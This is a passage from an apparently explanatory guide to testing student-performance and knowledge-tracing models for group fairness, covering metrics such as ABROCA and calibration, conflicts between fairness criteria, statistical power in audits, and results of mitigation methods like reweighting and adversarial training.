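The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no values in common. In the example, 56% of group A and 44% of group B are at 0.8, and the shares are reversed at 0.2, so MADD is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. Verger and colleagues also plot the distributions, which can reveal that a model gives most of one group nearly the same prediction.

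Like statistical parity, MADD does not use actual outcomes. In the example, a perfect model would predict 1 for every student with mastery and 0 for everyone else. Its MADD would be 0.40, worse than the imperfect model's. MADD also does not measure how far apart predictions are. If everyone in group A had a prediction of 0.50 and everyone in group B had 0.51, MADD would be 2, the maximum.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which avoids this second problem. This distance is the average amount by which one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's, which is 0.01 in that case.

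Other definitions compare individuals instead of groups. Kizilcec and Lee describe individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar students, and counterfactual fairness, which requires the same prediction if the student belonged to a different group and nothing else changed. Standard BKT gives two students with identical answers the same estimate, whatever their background, so it appears to pass both tests. That estimate can still be wrong for one of them if their guess rates differ, so these definitions are poorly suited to finding the errors in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations.

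### Measures for predicted scores

For predicted scores, the tester should compare each group's signed error in points and its mean absolute error. Two groups can have errors of similar size in opposite directions, as in the MATHia study, and a teacher will tend to overlook struggling students in a group whose scores the model overestimates. The Wasserstein distance also works for scores, but it measures only differences between the groups' predictions, and those differences may be justified.

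Borchers and Baker describe another approach, which tests how well students' group membership explains the model's errors. The less it explains, the fairer the model. The test can cover several attributes at once, but the tester still needs the signed errors to know which groups the model overestimates.

The tester can check calibration by comparing the actual results of students with the same predicted score. Comparing the predictions of students with the same actual score is another form of grouping by outcome, so even a well-calibrated model can fail that test. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 70 in group A and 60 in group B. If a calibrated model explains half the variation within each group, its predictions will tend to be closer to the group's average than the actual scores are. Among students with an actual score of 65, its average prediction will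 be 67.5 in group A and 62.5 in group B.

For models that mark essays, Kizilcec and Lee suggest comparing the model's scores with human markers' scores for each group of students. This can reveal bias that the model has added, but not bias that it shares with the markers.

### Why the criteria conflict

The example satisfies equalised odds but fails statistical parity and calibration by group. No model that makes mistakes could satisfy all three, because the groups have different base rates.

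The conflict with statistical parity arises because the share of each group for which the tutor ends practice depends on the base rate. This share is the base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining proportion of the group times the false positive rate. It is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 in group A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 in group B. When both groups have the same error rates, their shares are equal only if their base rates are equal or if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which would make the predictions no better than guesses.

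Chouldechova proved the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. Write b for the base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that are right, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a developer requires a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rate has to be 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% in group A and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13% in group B. Students without mastery in group A would then be more than twice as likely as those in group B to move on too early.

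Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They required calibration by group and two kinds of balance, meaning that both groups have the same average prediction x for students with mastery and the same average prediction y for students without it. In a calibrated group, the average prediction equals the base rate b, so b = bx + (1 − b)y, which rearranges to b/(1 − b) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). They also proved that if a model approximately meets all three conditions, the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or the model's predictions nearly perfect.

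Correcting the example's calibration leaves the two groups with very different true positive rates. A developer could change the two predictions to 0.86 and 0.27 in group A and to 0.73 and 0.14 in group B, so that they are calibrated in each group. If the tutor ends practice at 0.75, it would then do so for 560 students in group A and none in group B, giving true positive rates of 80% and 0%. A model with a wider range of predictions would have a smaller gap, but it couldn't remove the conflict.

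Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The tool was roughly calibrated for both Black and white defendants, but its error rates for the two groups were very different. According to Kizilcec and Lee, researchers have since shown the same conflict in automated English tests and in predictions of which university students are at risk.

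The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of models. In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared six models on five datasets. The table shows results for four of the models, which predicted who would pass the bar exam, on records of 20,798 US law students. The last four columns measure differences between white and non-white students, so lower values are fairer. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

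| Model | Balanced accuracy | Statistical parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Decision tree | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Neural network | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| AdaFair | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Naive Bayes violates equalised odds the most and predictive parity the least. AdaFair, an algorithm designed to be fair, shows zero violation on two measures, apparently because it predicted that everyone would pass. If so, its predictive parity figure of 0.19 is just the difference between the groups' pass rates.

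### Which criterion should win in education

Gardner, Brooks and Baker reject statistical parity because it can stop a model from finding students who need help. If women drop out of a data science course more often than men, a model that must flag both groups at the same rate will miss some of the women who need help. They also object to equalised odds, because it applies at one threshold and a college may use the same prediction for several purposes. They prefer equal performance between groups across all thresholds, which ABROCA measures.

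Kizilcec and Lee suggest choosing a fairness measure according to the action that follows from the prediction. They consider statistical parity more suitable where students start from equal positions or where the action, such as academic probation, harms those it selects. For extra study support, they favour equalised odds or predictive parity, because both take account of who needs it. They also link the choice to beliefs about the data. A tester who thinks test scores accurately reflect ability will accept different predictions for groups with different scores, but one who thinks the groups have equal ability and score differently because of unequal schooling has a reason to want equal predictions.

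People on different sides of a decision may also want different measures. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker and equal error rates more to the person affected. A teacher wants to know how much to trust a report of mastery, while a student who has mastered a skill wants the same chance of moving on as others who have mastered it.

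For mastery decisions, Doroudi and Brunskill's criterion is the most convincing, because the purpose of practice is for students to learn the skill. A tutor normally uses one known threshold, so it matters less that equalised odds depends on the threshold, and ABROCA loses its main advantage. The criteria also conflict less severely, because a tutor can raise the share of students with mastery by giving them more practice, whereas a college can't choose its dropout rate when it makes a prediction.

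If practice continues until every student reaches the threshold, predictive parity means the same share of each group has mastered the skill at the end, which is the outcome Doroudi and Brunskill want. Students who give up or run out of time before reaching the threshold need to be counted separately. Comparisons within ability groups still matter because Chouldechova warns in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of her paper, that equal error rates overall don't guarantee equal rates at a finer level.

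### Accurate predictions that may not help

All of these measures compare predictions or decisions, and a model can do well on them without helping students. The best evidence for this comes from Wisconsin, where the state's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools each middle-school student's predicted chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who had predictions from Grade 8.

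The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk. But it underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for white students. White students with a predicted chance of about 35% and non-white students with a predicted chance of about 60% both graduated about 80% of the time. A school that helped the students with the lowest predictions first would therefore favour white students over non-white students with the same risk, even though the predictions for non-white students were more accurate.

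To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who should otherwise be alike. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), which doesn't establish a benefit or rule out a substantial one. The estimate is based on 1,888 students near the cut-off. Because it compares two labels, it can't show what would have happened without the system.

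One possible explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what help students received. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023 while it explored other data tools.

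Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state didn't need individual predictions to direct help. Information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and demographics, was enough to identify a group of students who were just as suitable for support. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and their argument depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are. They caution against applying it to places such as New York City.

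*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue more generally that increasing the number of people a programme can screen helps more than improving its predictions, unless the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

Some evidence supports early-warning systems. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a randomised trial by Faria and colleagues in which the systems helped reduce chronic absence and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues describe the same trial, in 73 schools, as finding a small reduction in chronic absence and no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. The trial lasted one year, too short to measure graduation.

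A tutoring system acts on its predictions automatically, so it does not rely on schools to act on them. But more practice may not help a student who needs a different explanation. A tester should therefore measure what each group has learned as well as how accurately the model predicts their answers.

### Matching the measure to the decision

For mastery decisions, the tester can give students a short test with no hints when practice ends. To detect overpractice, the tester can give the same test to a random sample of students before they reach the mastery threshold. The table lists what to compare between groups for these and other decisions.

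| Decision | Mistake that matters most | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| End practice on a skill | Moving on without mastery | Share who fail a short test after practice ends (predictive parity at the threshold) |
| Continue practice | Repeating a skill already mastered | Share who pass the same test before the threshold, and the number of further questions they get |
| Choose the next exercise | Work that is too hard or too easy | Signed error, and calibration near the target success rate |
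| Offer a limited number of places for extra help | Passing over students at equal or higher risk | Calibration near the cut-off, and the share of students needing help who get it |
| Place students on probation or in a lower track | Selecting students who would have done well | False positive rate, with statistical parity as a further check |
| Report a predicted score to a teacher | Overlooking a student who needs support | Signed error in points, and mean absolute error |
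| Choose a model before anyone has set a threshold | Ranking one group's students less well | Each group's AUC, the AUC gap and ABROCA |
| Screen a model before outcomes are known | Unexplained differences in predictions | MADD or the Wasserstein distance, followed by a check against outcomes |

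## Telling a real gap from chance

A model that works equally well for two groups of students will still almost never score exactly the same on both, because one group's test data may happen to contain more careless mistakes or lucky guesses. Whichever fairness measure testers choose, they need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce, and how large a real gap would have to be for them to detect it with their data.

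### Why a fair model has an ABROCA above zero

Suppose a model has the same true AUC for two groups, but chance makes the measured AUC 0.03 higher for group A in half of all samples and 0.03 higher for group B in the other half. The average signed difference is zero, but the average size of the difference is 0.03. ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, also ignores direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out.

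Borchers and Baker simulated two groups of equal size with identical true ROC curves and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test observations in total, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The ABROCA that arises by chance falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. With 100 observations, nearly all the samples had an ABROCA above 0.03, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of bias.

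Chance values were higher when 90% of students belonged to one group or 90% had the same outcome, and highest when both were true. With 1,000 test students, a 10% minority and a 10% dropout rate, only about ten minority students drop out, and that group's whole ROC curve depends on them.

ABROCA's main advantage over a simple difference in AUC is that it detects ROC curves that cross. This is most useful when two groups have similar AUCs, but ABROCA is also least reliable then, because the curves easily cross by chance.

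Other measures have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed through proofs and simulations that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average. Chance inflates the AUC gap more when there are more groups. If every group has the same true AUC and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured AUC is about 0.03 for two groups and 0.12 for 24. A tester could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across 24 home languages than across two genders.

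For audits with many groups, Lum and colleagues recommend calculating the variance of the groups' results and subtracting the average squared standard error. For example, AUCs of 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80 have a variance of 0.00067 and a standard deviation of 0.026. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.02, the corrected variance is 0.00027 and the corrected standard deviation is 0.016.

An uncertainty interval for this variance needs a larger correction because bootstrap resampling adds noise of its own. In a simulation of 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero. When Lum and colleagues subtracted roughly twice the squared standard error in each resample, more than 99% of the intervals included zero.

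### How much data an audit needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) used simulation to estimate the power of a test for ABROCA. With 1,000 test observations, half from each group, power reached 80% only if the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 observations.

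Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about six times as many observations as detecting a difference of 0.05, or more than 12,000, because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Unbalanced data require even larger samples. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, power stayed low for a difference of 0.1 even with 2,000 observations. Borchers notes that test sets in higher-education studies rarely exceed 2,000, so many studies that found no bias could easily have missed it.

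These figures hold only if every observation is independent, but knowledge-tracing data contain many answers from each student. If each student gives m answers and the correlation between one student's answers is r, then n answers carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 answers per student and a correlation of 0.05, 12,000 answers carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide for AUC.

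Results for very small groups are almost meaningless. In *Beyond "Biased or Not"* (2026), Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi simulated a model with a true AUC of 0.9 for everyone. One group had ten people, only one of whom had the outcome, so the group's AUC depended entirely on where the model ranked that person. The middle 90% of the measured AUC differences ran from 0.34 against the small group to 0.12 in its favour.

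### Testing a gap step by step

1. Before looking at the results, list the groups, the measures, the definition of success and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Calculate each group's AUC, the signed difference and ABROCA, using students who were not in the training data.
3. To get an interval for the signed difference, draw students with replacement within each group, keep all of a student's answers together, and recalculate the difference. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.
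4. To find the chance level of ABROCA, shuffle the group labels among the students, again keeping each student's answers together, and recalculate it. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the real one, counting the real one among them.
5. Correct the p-values for the number of comparisons.
6. Retrain the model with several random seeds, which control the random choices made in training, and repeat the comparison.

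Step 4 requires shuffling whole students because shuffling individual answers would split an unusual student's 200 answers between the two groups. The shuffled groups would then be more alike than real groups of students are, and the chance level would be too low.

The signed difference is a better basis for a bootstrap interval than ABROCA. ABROCA can't be negative, so its interval will exclude zero even if the model is fair.

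Audits make many comparisons, so their results need correcting for chance findings. With 44 comparisons and no real gaps, about two will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/44. The tester finds the largest k that meets this limit and treats the first k results as real gaps. This aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes another approach, by Cherian and Candès, which calculates bounds on the gaps for all groups at once.

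Too few shuffles can make it impossible for a real gap to pass the correction. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If only one of 44 gaps is real, its p-value must be below about 0.0011 to pass, which requires at least 879 shuffles.

The seeds matter because two training runs can produce equally accurate models with different gaps. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times to predict people's incomes. Overall performance barely changed, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples, and the gap changed substantially even between consecutive passes through the data.

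A developer could make a model look fair by reporting only the training run with the smallest gap. A tester should report the range of gaps across runs and the gap for the version that students will use. If repeated retraining takes too much computing, Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring the gap at several points in one run, after different numbers of passes through the training data.

### What shuffling the labels tests

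Shuffling group labels shows what would happen if the two groups were alike in every way, including their base rates. Real groups often have different base rates, so the test can report a gap in error rates where none exists. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated two groups of 200 people each, with base rates of 80% and 20%. The model missed 10% of positive cases in both groups. A shuffling test that should have reported a gap in this miss rate 5% of the time reported one 12% of the time.

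Dividing the difference by its standard error, both in the real data and after every shuffle, lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%. For knowledge tracing, a tester can do the same with the signed AUC difference, estimating its standard error by bootstrapping students. For dropout models, a simpler fix is to shuffle group labels separately among the students who left and those who stayed. This doesn't work for knowledge tracing, because most students give both right and wrong answers.

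A valid test can show that the AUCs differ but not why. Range restriction can cause such a difference, so a tester who finds a significant gap should repeat the comparison within ability groups.

### Four deep models on Eedi

Dang and colleagues followed most of these steps in an audit of DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT. They bootstrapped students, shuffled labels among students 200 times and corrected for 44 comparisons. They also planted a known gap in artificial data and confirmed that their code found it.

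The larger dataset contains 15.9 million answers to maths questions on Eedi. The test data included 1,702 poorer pupils (those eligible for free school meals or similar support) and 5,085 pupils recorded as ineligible.

| Model | AUC, all pupils | ABROCA, poorer and other pupils | 95% interval | ABROCA, boys and girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.013–0.025 | 0.002 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.012–0.025 | 0.003 |
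| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.012–0.025 | 0.003 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.016–0.030 | 0.004 |

For poorer pupils, the real ABROCA was larger than in any shuffle with every model, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The AUC was lower for poorer pupils by 0.018 with the first three models and by 0.023 with AKT. These differences match the ABROCA values, so the ROC curves hardly cross and ABROCA adds little to the signed difference in AUC.

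The cause of the gap is less clear. Poorer pupils answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the others, and had fewer answers each (148 against 180). Having fewer earlier answers could make their later ones harder to predict, and a different spread of ability could lower their AUC. Comparing pupils with similar earlier attainment would help to separate these explanations, but Dang and colleagues didn't do this.

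AKT was the most accurate model and had the largest gap. Its interval overlaps with those of the other models, but the models made predictions for the same pupils, so a paired bootstrap compares them more precisely. AKT's ABROCA was 0.005 higher than DKT's, with a paired bootstrap interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068. Retraining each model with three seeds changed its ABROCA by at most 0.0006.

Unlike the other three models, AKT estimates a difficulty for each question. When Dang and colleagues removed this component, AKT's AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, close to DKT's results. AKT's AUC had been 0.017 higher for pupils under 13 than for those aged 16 and over, but without the component it was 0.004 lower for the younger group. One possible explanation, which Dang and colleagues didn't test, is that different groups of pupils tend to receive different questions.

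AKT probably predicts poorer pupils' answers better than DKT does, although Dang and colleagues conclude that disadvantaged groups "pay part of the bill" for its accuracy. AKT's overall AUC is 0.042 higher than DKT's, while the gap between poorer pupils and others is only 0.005 wider, so poorer pupils probably gained nearly as much accuracy as everyone else.

### Open University results and the pass mark

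The second dataset covers 166,875 assessment submissions by 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The models predicted whether each submission would score at least 70. In this dataset, the models had a lower AUC for women than for men, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019. All four models had p-values of 0.025 or less, but SAKT's result was not significant after the correction.

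The deprivation of a student's home area made no detectable difference (ABROCA of 0.004 to 0.005, p-values of about 0.75 or more). DKT's bootstrap interval for this comparison was 0.005 to 0.018, which excludes zero even though about three-quarters of the shuffles produced an ABROCA at least as large as the real one.

These conclusions depended on the mark that counted as success. The official pass mark is 40, but about 96% of submissions reach it, so Dang and colleagues chose 70, which 70% reach. When they repeated the audit with a mark of 60, the gender gap was no longer significant for any model (ABROCA 0.007 to 0.014). With a mark of 40, ABROCA rose to between 0.032 and 0.039 for both gender and area deprivation, and all results were significant before correction.

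The larger ABROCA values at the threshold of 40 are weaker evidence than they look. Only about 1,100 of the 29,000 test submissions scored below 40, and such an imbalance raises the ABROCA expected by chance. The p-values went up to 0.045, and a p-value that high would remain significant after correction for 44 comparisons only if at least 40 of the 44 p-values were 0.045 or lower.

The three marks also define different outcomes, so the results needn't agree. A model may predict equally well which men and which women will reach 60, but not which will fail. The tester should choose the mark that matches the decision. If the university wants to help students who might fail, that mark is 40, even though testing at 40 needs more data. Choosing the mark after seeing the results would let a developer pick the most favourable one. *Same Model, Different People* describes similar research in which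 choices about design and evaluation gave one model very different fairness scores.

The random seed also had a larger effect on this smaller dataset. Across three seeds, the ABROCA for gender varied by up to 0.0034 and other values by up to 0.005. Depending on the seed, two or three models had a gender gap that remained significant after correction.

### Gaps on individual skills

An average over all questions can hide larger gaps on particular skills, as it did for weaker readers in MATHia. Dang and colleagues calculated AKT's ABROCA between poorer and other Eedi pupils for each of 195 skills with at least 100 test answers from both groups. They estimated the ABROCA expected by chance for each skill by shuffling labels.

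| | Real groups | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Median skill | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| 90th percentile | 0.055 | 0.042 |

The shuffled results show that a typical skill would have an ABROCA of 0.018 even if the two groups were alike, because the smaller group had a median of only 880 answers per skill. The real median of 0.029 is therefore not good evidence that gaps on single skills are usually wider than the overall gap of 0.023. The real values are still higher than the shuffled ones, so some skills probably do have gaps. After correction, the gaps on 39 of the 195 skills were significant.

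That count is probably too high, and Dang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, because their test shuffled single answers and so ignored the correlation between answers from the same pupil. If, for example, each pupil gave five answers on a skill and the correlation between them was 0.1, the noise would be about 18% larger and the median chance level would rise from 0.018 to 0.021. The difference between the medians would remain, but some of the 39 skills would no longer be significant.

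The worst skill had an ABROCA of 0.122, five times the overall value. The largest of 195 noisy results is usually large partly by chance, so the gap on that skill would probably be smaller in new data. A tester can use half of the students to find the worst skills and the other half to measure the gaps on those skills.

### Near-equal results for BKT

Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about BKT. They tested it on 5,856 MATHia students from 12 schools in one north-eastern US district, using four-fold cross-validation split by student. BKT's overall AUC was 0.782.

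| Group | Students | AUC | Standard deviation across the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically disadvantaged | 4,191 | 0.783 | 0.001 |
| Not disadvantaged | 1,665 | 0.779 | 0.002 |
| English learners | 1,296 | 0.790 | 0.002 |
| Not English learners | 4,560 | 0.780 | 0.001 |
| Asian | 132 | 0.769 | 0.015 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 14 | 0.786 | 0.013 |

The largest gap between racial groups was 0.017, and the largest between groups defined by two attributes, such as race and special needs, was 0.033. Zambrano and colleagues concluded that the models weren't biased against any group. Choi and colleagues object that a single figure of 0.033 can't support this conclusion without an uncertainty interval, especially when one group has so few students.

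The objection is right for the small groups, where the data can't establish either bias or fairness. It is much weaker for economic disadvantage, because both groups are large, the average student completed 1,425 problem steps, and the AUCs barely varied across the four parts. The AUC was 0.004 higher for disadvantaged students, and if it had been 0.02 lower, the study would almost certainly have detected the difference.

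Both audits found almost no gender gap in maths. Their results on poverty differ by more than chance is likely to explain, but they needn't conflict, because the audits tested different models in different settings. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that their results were similar across groups partly because the sample was large and all the students were in one district. The Eedi sample is larger, so of these two reasons only the shared district could help explain the difference. About 72% of the students in Zambrano and colleagues' sample were disadvantaged, compared with 25% of the Eedi test pupils whose status was recorded, so the labels may also separate different kinds of students in the two samples.

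The Eedi results suggest that the setting may matter more than the model. DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT without its difficulty component work in different ways, yet all four had the same ABROCA of 0.018. Running BKT on Eedi and DKT on MATHia would test this. Until someone does, the MATHia result is weak evidence that BKT would treat poorer pupils equally on another platform.

Neither audit would necessarily detect signed errors like those for weaker readers in MATHia, which can leave each group's AUC unchanged.

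### Whether a gap of 0.02 matters

When AUC is 0.02 lower, the model correctly ranks two fewer out of 100 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. DKT lost about this much per year on ASSISTments. A gap of this size probably has little effect if a tutor uses the predictions only to choose the next exercise, because the model updates its estimate after every answer.

The same gap could matter more to a college that offers support once a semester. Suppose a dropout model has an AUC of 0.765 for one group and 0.747 for another, and its risk scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the college is willing to contact 20% of the students who would have stayed anyway, it will reach 57% of future dropouts in the first group and 54% in the second. For every 1,000 dropouts in each group, about 30 more in the second group would get no offer of help.

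A model can also have a small AUC gap but a larger gap in its decisions. When Dang and colleagues counted every prediction above 0.5 on Eedi as "correct", the larger of the two differences in error rates between poorer and other pupils was about 9 percentage points for all four models. Part of this gap follows from the groups' different base rates, so it isn't proof of unfairness. Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA because it distinguishes AKT from the other models, but a school that acts on a threshold has more reason to investigate the 9-point gap.

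Dang and colleagues argue that gaps of about 0.02 matter because they are systematic and affect disadvantaged groups, but they don't claim that the gaps harm pupils. Showing harm would require studying the tutor's decisions. The audit also doesn't report signed errors, so we can't tell whether the models overestimate or underestimate poorer pupils. If they overestimate them, those pupils might move on too early.

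A large enough sample makes even a trivial gap statistically significant, so a significance test can't show whether a gap matters. Borchers doesn't propose a minimum gap that matters, because it depends on how serious a wrong decision would be and how easily someone could correct it. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of asking whether a model is "biased or not".

A tester can compare the interval for the gap with the limit set in the first step. If the limit is 0.02, an interval from 0.005 to 0.015 indicates a real but acceptable gap, while one from 0.03 to 0.05 indicates a gap that is too large. With an interval from −0.04 to 0.06, the difference isn't significant, but the audit needs more data because the interval includes gaps larger than the limit.

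Choi and colleagues built a model of college dropout whose AUC was 0.032 higher for women than for men, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because they resampled all 3,630 students, including the 70% used to train the model. With only the test students, the interval would be nearly twice as wide. A college that allows a gap of at most 0.02 could neither approve nor reject the model on this evidence.

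## What to do when a model fails the test

A remedy is likely to work only if it addresses the cause of the failure, so the tester should look for the cause before anyone changes the model. The table lists four common causes, a result that points to each, and the remedy to try first.

| Cause | Result that points to it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data from a group | Predictions for the group improve as training includes more of its students | Collect more data from that group |
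| A skill missing from the model | The gap appears on word problems but not on numerical ones | Add the skill |
| A new context | A model trained on local data does better for the same students | Retrain or adjust the model with local outcomes |
| A badly placed threshold | The probabilities are right in each group, but wrong decisions are more common in one | Move the threshold |

If a group's AUC is low only because its students are alike in ability, the model may not need to change. The tester should also set aside some students' data for a final check, because a developer who tries several remedies and keeps the one that scores best is choosing partly by chance.

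### Missing data: reweighting and oversampling

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. In the usual version, an example from group g with outcome y gets this weight:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g, y) is the share of training examples that come from group g and have outcome y. Among the Eedi test pupils whose free-school-meal status is recorded, about 58% of all answers were correct, compared with 53% of poorer pupils' answers. At those rates, a correct answer from a poorer pupil would have a weight of 1.11 and a wrong answer 0.88. For the other pupils, the weights would be 0.97 and 1.04. After weighting, both groups appear to have answered 58% of questions correctly.

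These weights don't make up for a shortage of data. Each group's total weight stays the same, so a group that supplies 5% of the answers still has 5% of the influence. When the groups have similar base rates, the weights are close to 1 and are unlikely to change the model much.

On Eedi, Dang and colleagues found that reweighting left ABROCA between poorer and other pupils unchanged, at 0.018 for three models and 0.023 for AKT, and lowered each model's AUC by 0.001. On MATHia, Stinar and colleagues found that with reweighting, the difference in predicted mastery between weaker and stronger readers went from 7.7 to 7.8 percentage points in one year and didn't change in the next. The 26-point difference on the skill "apply exponent" didn't shrink either. The researchers suggest that reweighting misses gaps on single skills because it works on the dataset as a whole, where there was little unfairness.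 BKT also has only a few parameters per skill, which all students share, so reweighting can't correct the model for one group alone.

Oversampling copies examples from a small group until it is as large as the others. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, tried it with data on 215 Advanced Placement statistics students at seven Indiana high schools. Their models predicted who would score too low on the exam to earn college credit. Balancing the data by race raised accuracy but significantly widened the gap between racial groups in how often the models flagged students as at risk.

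The accuracy gain may not be real. Cheng and colleagues appear to have copied students' records before splitting the data, so copies of the same student could be in both the training and test sets. The smaller racial group also had only about 25 students, and copying their records adds no information about other students like them.

### Where changing the training data did help

Lin and Stinar (*Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, 2026) compared four ways of changing the training data, using four sets of student grades with 145 to 714 students each. They trained a random forest to predict who would pass and compared the results for men and women.

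The clearest success was reweighting on a maths course. The original model's predicted pass rates differed by 27 percentage points between men and women, although the real rates differed by only 7. Reweighting cut the predicted difference to 4 points and raised AUC from 0.58 to 0.61. On a Portuguese course, it cut the predicted difference from 9 points to 1 without lowering AUC. But the real difference there was also 9 points, so reweighting may have made the predictions too high for one group and too low for the other.

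The other methods were less reliable. SMOTE, which creates artificial student records by blending real ones, widened the predicted difference on the maths course to 32 points. The disparate impact remover, which shifts each group's input values to make their distributions more alike, nearly closed the difference but lowered AUC to 0.44, worse than guessing. On a physics course, the same method raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.89, a jump so large that a tester should suspect leakage.

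Reweighting probably worked on the maths course because the model had greatly exaggerated a real difference. On MATHia, BKT had understated the real difference between readers, so reweighting had no exaggeration to remove. The studies also measured different things. Reweighting makes the outcome look unrelated to the group, which tends to bring predicted pass rates together. ABROCA on Eedi measured how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones within each group, which equalising the groups' base rates does little to improve. Some of the changes could also be chance, because the grade datasets are small and Lin and Stinar give no uncertainty intervals.

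A developer who suspects that the model has too little data on a group can check by training it on a quarter, half and then all of the group's students. If the group's AUC is still rising when all of them are included, more data should help. If it levelled off early, the poor performance probably has another cause.

### Hiding group membership from the model

Adversarial training is meant for a model that infers a student's group and uses it in its predictions. The developer adds a second network, the adversary, which predicts the student's group from the main model's hidden state. Training adjusts the adversary to make its predictions more accurate, and adjusts the main model to make them less accurate. A setting called λ controls how much weight the main model's training gives to hiding the group relative to predicting answers. If training succeeds, the hidden state no longer reveals the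 group.

Dang and colleagues tried this on the same four models. With λ at 1, the adversary did no better than chance, so the method was working as intended. ABROCA on Eedi still didn't improve for any model, and AUC fell by between 0.004 and 0.007.

On the Open University data, the method had little effect on three models but made AKT much less accurate. AKT's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711, while its ABROCA between men and women fell from 0.019 to 0.004. The improvement in ABROCA wasn't statistically significant, because a much less accurate model gives noisier results. Lower values of λ had almost no effect, so no setting offered a useful compromise between fairness and accuracy. Dang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states probably held little group information to begin with, and that the gaps had other causes, perhaps noisier answers or less data for some groups.

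*Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026), a survey, describes newer training methods. One of them, FairWISA, infers likely groups when the data have no demographic labels, then retrains the model to reduce unfairness between them. The results above are a good reason to audit any such method on the tutor's own data before relying on it.

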